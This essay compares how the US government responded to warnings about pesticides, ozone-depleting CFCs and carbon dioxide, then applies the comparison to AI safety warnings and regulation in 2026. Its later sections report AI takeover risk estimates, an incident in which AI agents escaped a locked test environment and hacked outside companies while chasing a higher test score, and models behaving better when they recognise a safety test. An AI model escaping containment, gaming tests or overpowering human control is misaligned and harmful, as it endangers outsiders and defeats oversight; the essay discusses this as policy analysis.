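Public pressure had a limited effect even on pesticides. It was already strong in 1963, but the only quick change in the law cost the industry little. The government cancelled DDT's main uses only after the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups went to court. Organized plaintiffs could keep up the pressure for years, which newspaper readers and television viewers were unlikely to do.

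General concern about the environment was not enough to get carbon dioxide regulated either. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year, but the government still only funded research on carbon dioxide. The greenhouse effect itself became front-page news in the late 1980s, but the government set no limits on carbon dioxide emissions for more than two decades afterward.

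Public pressure may not be a separate cause, either. People may have worried about pesticides because they saw dead birds, and ignored carbon dioxide because they saw no harm from it. If so, the visibility of the hazards would explain both the pressure and the action. Studying an invisible hazard that caused public alarm would help separate the effects of visibility from those of public pressure.

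### The ozone warning of 1974

Ozone depletion was such a hazard. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could destroy this ozone.

CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere without breaking down. Strong ultraviolet light there knocks off a chlorine atom, which then takes part in two reactions:

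1. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
2. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms join, and the chlorine is free to attack more ozone.

Because the chlorine survives, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

This warning resembled the one about carbon dioxide. The gases were invisible and harmless to breathe, they spread around the world, and they would stay in the air for decades. Nobody had yet measured any damage. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued use would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone, but gave a range of 2 to 20 percent. Manufacturers argued that the theory was unproven.

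Congress still gave the EPA power to protect the ozone layer in 1977, and a federal ban on most CFC spray cans took effect in 1978, four years after the warning. Many consumers had already stopped buying them. Molina and Rowland had publicly called for an end to CFC emissions, and within months of their paper an environmental group had asked a federal agency to ban the spray cans.

The ban only partly succeeded, because companies kept using CFCs to make refrigerators, foam and electronics, and these uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the Antarctic loss, but the negotiators could no longer treat ozone depletion as only theoretical. Later amendments turned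 the cuts into a phase-out.

The ozone case weakens several explanations for the slow response to carbon dioxide:

- **The hazard was invisible and lay in the future.** So was ozone depletion when the United States banned the spray cans.
- **The science was too uncertain.** The Academy's estimates of ozone loss varied widely for years, and by 1984 had fallen to 2 to 4 percent. Governments still signed the treaty.
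- **One country could achieve little alone.** The United States went ahead before most others did, and the treaty came later.
- **Industry resistance was decisive.** The manufacturers opposed the first controls and lost. DuPont, the largest of them, came out in favor of international limits in 1986.

The case weakens the explanation based on cost and substitutes much less. A company could replace the gas in a spray can with another propellant or a pump, and few consumers would have minded. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the replacements. Coal and oil companies had no similar product to sell in place of fuel.

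The ozone case also supports the idea that public pressure and a specific request matter. People worried about the ozone layer could stop buying spray cans, and officials could ban them without reorganizing the economy. Skin cancer was also a more personal threat than a change in average temperature. Ozone had all of these advantages, so the case cannot show which mattered most.

Better institutions alone cannot explain why the government acted on ozone. By 1974 the country had the EPA, stronger environmental laws and experienced campaigners, none of which existed in 1965. But scientists also warned the same agencies and public about carbon dioxide in the 1970s, and the government funded a research program.

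### What a modest response could have been

The cost of controlling carbon dioxide was probably the biggest practical difference between the two hazards, but no one had estimated it by 1965. Nordhaus estimated it in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), a working paper for a research institute in Austria.

Nordhaus already had a computer model of the world's energy system. It calculated the cheapest way to supply electricity, industry, homes and transport from coal, oil, gas, shale and uranium over six periods of 25 years. He added the carbon dioxide that each fuel releases and a simple account of how carbon moves between the air, plants and the sea. Then he set a limit on carbon dioxide in the air and used the model to find the cheapest way to stay below it. The model also produced a carbon price, which measures how much people would gain if allowed to emit one more ton.

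The table gives Nordhaus's results in 1970 dollars per ton of carbon. The years are the midpoints of his periods.

| Limit on carbon dioxide | Price in 1970 | Price in 1995 | Price in 2020 | Total cost as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the original level | $0.01 | $0.07 | $0.87 | 0.03 percent |
| Twice the original level | $0.05 | $0.57 | $8.24 | 0.05 percent |
| 1.5 times the original level | $0.15 | $1.80 | $28.20 | 0.14 percent |

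Even under the strictest limit, the first price was only 15 cents per ton of carbon. Coal cost about $25 per ton of carbon, so this would have added 0.6 percent. In the model, people hardly reduced their energy use but switched to nuclear power, and they did not need to change anything until around 2020. Nordhaus concluded that there was "a comfortable amount of time" for more research and planning.

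His paper therefore weakens the claim that nobody could reasonably have asked for control, because it shows that control did not have to be ruinous. But it also suggests that a government could have waited decades to reduce emissions, as long as it was ready to act when the time came.

The results were much less certain than they look in the table. Nordhaus assumed that the whole world would cooperate efficiently and that nuclear power would be cheap and plentiful. He discounted future costs by 10 percent a year, which makes the cost of cuts late in the next century look small. He also called his way of choosing the limits "deeply unsatisfactory". He accepted a doubling partly because he thought it would cause only 0.6°C to 2.4°C of warming. He said that a rise of more than 2°C or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Scientists now expect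 a doubling to cause 3°C of warming, which would reach that point.

Nordhaus also badly overestimated future emissions. His model projected that, without controls, the world would release 36.6 billion tons of carbon a year around 2020. Fossil fuels released 10.5 billion tons in 2025. That is close to the 10 billion on his strictest path, but emissions on that path then fall by more than half by 2045. Carbon dioxide in the air has already passed his strictest limit, 1.5 times the original level.

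A modest response in 1965 could have started with a study like this one. Economists already used the same mathematical method, and the subpanel had good statistics on fuel. The study would have given Johnson a rough cost to compare with the rough estimate of warming, and officials could have weighed the two when they planned power plants.

Johnson could also have applied Tukey's idea of taxing pollution to carbon at a very low rate. At Nordhaus's 5 cents a ton, and with the United States releasing about 30 percent of the world's 3.8 billion tons of carbon in 1970, the tax would have raised:

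3.8 billion × 0.30 × $0.05 = $57 million a year

This was nearly three times what the government spent on all climate research in 1974. The tax would have reduced emissions very little, but it would have paid for Keeling's measurements and several new stations, and given the Treasury a reason to count carbon. Congress might well have rejected the tax, since it did not adopt a general pollution tax either.

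The cheapest step would have been a new review, which needed no new tax. Revelle's subpanel expected useful predictions within two or three years, so Johnson could have ordered the review for 1968 and asked the reviewers to recommend what to do about fuel. They would have had Manabe and Wetherald's much narrower estimate of warming. If later presidents had continued the reviews, Carter's officials would have had a current estimate of the danger and the cost of avoiding it before they proposed spending $88 billion on synthetic fuels.

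## How far the comparison with warnings about artificial intelligence holds

A regular review of what rising carbon dioxide meant for fuel policy would have prepared Johnson's successors to act without committing them to anything. In 2026 many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) asked the US government for similar preparation, and some asked for much more. Several writers have compared warnings about AI with earlier warnings about climate change or pesticides, usually to argue that governments should respond faster this time.

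### The AI warnings of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended this approach, arguing that companies and governments would be too late if they laid no groundwork.

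Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, was much more alarmed. He opened a lecture in Toronto in November by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would "call the shots" and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

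Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require developers to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted limits on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe this as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, but he opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

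David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a big laboratory can afford the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Sacks co-chairs the president's science and technology council, a present-day counterpart of PSAC. PSAC wrote the warnings of the 1960s, whereas Sacks was a leading critic of the plan in 2026.

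### What the government did

President Donald Trump's main response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

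The accord came two months after the July statement, much faster than anything the government did about carbon dioxide after 1965. But it left the companies to police themselves. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had reported in October that lawmakers saw the industry's leaders as a growing political liability.

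This could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill, though the White House may resist it. Congress changed the pesticide law within a year of PSAC's 1963 report. To match that pace after the July statement, it would have to pass an AI law by the summer of 2027.

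### Writers who compare AI with climate or pesticides

Munteanu's *The Insidious Threat of Artificial Intelligence* begins with Rachel Carson's warning that DDT spread beyond where people sprayed it. Munteanu uses the example to argue that a technology can do its job well and still cause harm elsewhere. But she includes in Carson's 1962 warning the thinning of birds' eggshells, which researchers established only later. Mistakes like this make an old warning look better supported than it was at the time, which makes a new one look weak by comparison.

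Most of the other writers compare AI with climate change as a whole. The Bradford Era's *Time to keep AI in check now* (2023) grouped that year's AI warnings with earlier scientists' warnings that policymakers had ignored, including those on climate and nuclear weapons. This account is too simple for 1965, when Roger Revelle's subpanel asked mainly for research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also argued in 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis and must not delay. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reprints his suggestion that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

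The Ethics Centre contrasts forty years of climate policy, including the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, with a few underfunded AI safety institutes. But this compares a mature field with a new one. In the late 1960s, one station in Hawaii and another in Antarctica measured carbon dioxide, and no treaty or institute was devoted to it. By that standard, AI has received a great deal of attention very early.

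The essay *Governing the unprecedented* compares the two more carefully, arguing that scientific uncertainty, political inertia and the temptation to leave the burden to others are returning in the debate over AI, but that AI may compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career persuading people and businesses to care about climate change, describes the AI debates as surprisingly familiar in form, but adds that some of the risks may move much faster. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, sees a shared fear of a point of no return. For the climate this is a temperature threshold, and for AI it is the moment when systems begin to improve themselves.

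### Disputed harm, large benefits and other countries

The size of the harm is at least as uncertain for AI as it was for carbon dioxide. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Christiano puts them at about one in two for the next three years without a slowdown. They are partly describing different futures, since Amodei assumes people will choose well. In 1965, Revelle's subpanel could trace most of its range of 0.6°C to 4°C to one unknown, the behavior of water vapor, and better models soon narrowed the range. Christiano's figure, however, is a judgment about how companies, governments and machines will behave, and no single experiment would settle it.

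AI is also very useful, like pesticides and fossil fuels. Amodei expects it to bring great advances in medicine and reduce poverty, and Trump has said that it will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. A government that slowed AI would delay some of these benefits, just as restricting fuel in 1965 would have made the country poorer.

No country can deal with either problem alone. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while restricting the export of advanced technology. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down broader coordination, though Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

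An agreement on AI should be easier in one respect, because billions of people burn fossil fuels but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Six firms were enough for the White House accord. This looks more like the market for CFCs, which a few manufacturers dominated, though the resemblance would weaken if capable models spread as free downloads. An agreement may be harder in another respect, because a country that holds back on AI may let a less careful rival take the lead, whereas a cut in emissions helps a little even if other countries do nothing.

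### Companies that warn about their own products

In 1963 scientists from chemical companies told PSAC's panel that their products were safe, whereas AI companies often say that their technology could be dangerous. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while laying out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion.

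People are more likely to believe a warning that could hurt the person who gives it. The prospectus is fairly weak evidence of this kind, because companies list dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's decisions to postpone releases and to delay training its next model by six weeks are better evidence, since they presumably cost the company money.

Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, and the ozone treaty provides a precedent for it. DuPont backed limits on CFCs when it could hope to sell the replacements, but this commercial interest did not make CFCs any safer. Amodei's rules could likewise burden Anthropic's smaller rivals and still reduce a real danger. Regulatory capture is therefore a better argument about who should write the rules than about whether rules are needed. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes roughly this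 position. He thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies also have a conflict of interest like that of the Department of Agriculture, which promoted farming while judging the safety of farm chemicals. A company can warn the public sincerely and still overrule its own staff when a product is due. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

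### Incidents without an agreed measurement

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the episode led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to pause the company's model training. The break-ins make AI look more like pesticides than like carbon dioxide, which had done no damage that scientists could identify by 1965.

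The incident proved that an AI system can break out of its restrictions and harm outsiders while pursuing a goal its developers gave it, but not that such systems could take over a country. PSAC's pesticide panel had similarly limited evidence in 1963. It knew that pesticides had killed robins and salmon, but it could not say whether small doses of DDT harmed people over a lifetime.

AI has nothing like Charles David Keeling's record of carbon dioxide. Because of his measurements, Revelle's worried subpanel in 1965 and the much calmer National Academy of Sciences panel in 1966 could agree that the gas was rising and argue about the effects. Researchers can measure how well an AI model does on tests or how much computing power its training took, but a government cannot tell from either number how close the model is to escaping human control. A model that recognizes a safety test may also behave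 better than usual.

Much of the best evidence is also inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Outsiders cannot easily check this, whereas any laboratory with the right instruments could repeat Keeling's measurements. Evaluators with employee-level access would help, and the part of Amodei's plan that calls for them is the nearest equivalent to the monitoring stations Revelle's subpanel wanted. Even an agreed measurement might not produce action, though. The carbon dioxide record was already convincing in 1965, but federal limits on greenhouse gases came more than four decades later.

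### A time scale of years

Revelle's subpanel looked 35 years ahead, while Christiano looked three years ahead and also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months". *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives his estimate of a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

If Christiano is even roughly right, the procedures that eventually dealt with DDT would be far too slow. Under the 1964 pesticide law, a manufacturer could keep selling a product for 330 days while it contested a cancellation, not counting the hearing:

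330 days ÷ (3 × 365 days) ≈ 30 percent of his three years

The nine years between PSAC's pesticide report and the cancellation of DDT would be three times as long as his whole period. Officials dealing with artificial intelligence would not have time to wait for a new generation of scientists to improve the forecasts, as officials did with the climate.

One advantage of a short-term forecast is that people can check it soon. Anyone who doubted the 25 percent figure for carbon dioxide in 1965 had to wait until 2000 to compare it with the result. By late 2029 it will be clear whether an AI takeover has happened. If none has, that would not prove Christiano wrong, because he gave a takeover only about even odds and expected less risk if governments intervened. But if several warnings of this kind passed without serious harm, officials would have good reason to discount the next one.

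### The warnings that did not come true

A skeptic can object that the comparison rests on a biased sample. People still discuss the carbon dioxide warning because carbon dioxide rose and the world warmed. They have mostly forgotten the warnings that proved wrong, so the remembered cases seem to suggest that governments should always listen to worried experts.

In December 1972 the scientists George Kukla and Robert Matthews wrote to Nixon to report a conference's conclusion that a severe natural cooling might come very soon. They wrote that at the current rate, temperatures could fall to ice-age levels in about a century. Instead, the world has warmed by more than 1°C since the nineteenth century. If Nixon had treated every expert warning as probably true, he would have had to prepare for both severe cooling and severe warming.

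Biologists are a closer parallel to the AI companies, because they too warned about their own work. In 1974 a group published an open letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Rogers, in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, calls the letter the first of its kind in the history of science and compares it with the AI letters of 2023. Researchers soon resumed the work under safety rules, and the epidemics of engineered bacteria that some had feared did not occur.

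People remember even PSAC's 1965 report selectively. Tukey's panel made more than 100 recommendations, but most people who mention it today mean one paragraph about carbon dioxide. To judge how reliable such advisers were, a historian would have to score all their predictions, including the ones about sewage and farm waste.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that some warnings look false because people acted on them. This is plausible for ozone, where governments phased out most of the gases that deplete it before the worst damage occurred. It is less convincing for the DNA experiments, because biologists relaxed their rules within a few years, once they learned the hazards were smaller than feared.

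They can also reply that a warning does not have to be probable to deserve a response. If *p* is the chance that it is right, *H* the harm that preparation would then prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing, preparation is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If only one such warning in twenty is right, a response is justified only when the predicted harm is more than twenty times the burden of responding. A poor record of past warnings therefore raises the standard for a response without ruling one out. The biologists' pause was short and imposed a fairly small burden. Outside evaluators or the tools that the July signatories wanted would also impose a fairly small one. Blocking the training of new models would be a much larger burden, so it needs stronger evidence.

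The formula has a weakness when the possible harm is human extinction, because an enormous *H* can justify almost any cost even if *p* is tiny. Someone then has to show that *p* is not negligible. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project faced this problem when they asked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* suggests that accepting a risk of three in a million may have been reasonable, given how much they thought depended on the bomb. The physicists could use known physics to calculate whether such a fire would sustain itself. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for AI, so an official who hears one expert say "a coin flip" and another say "very small" has to decide how much to spend without knowing *p* even to within a factor of ten.
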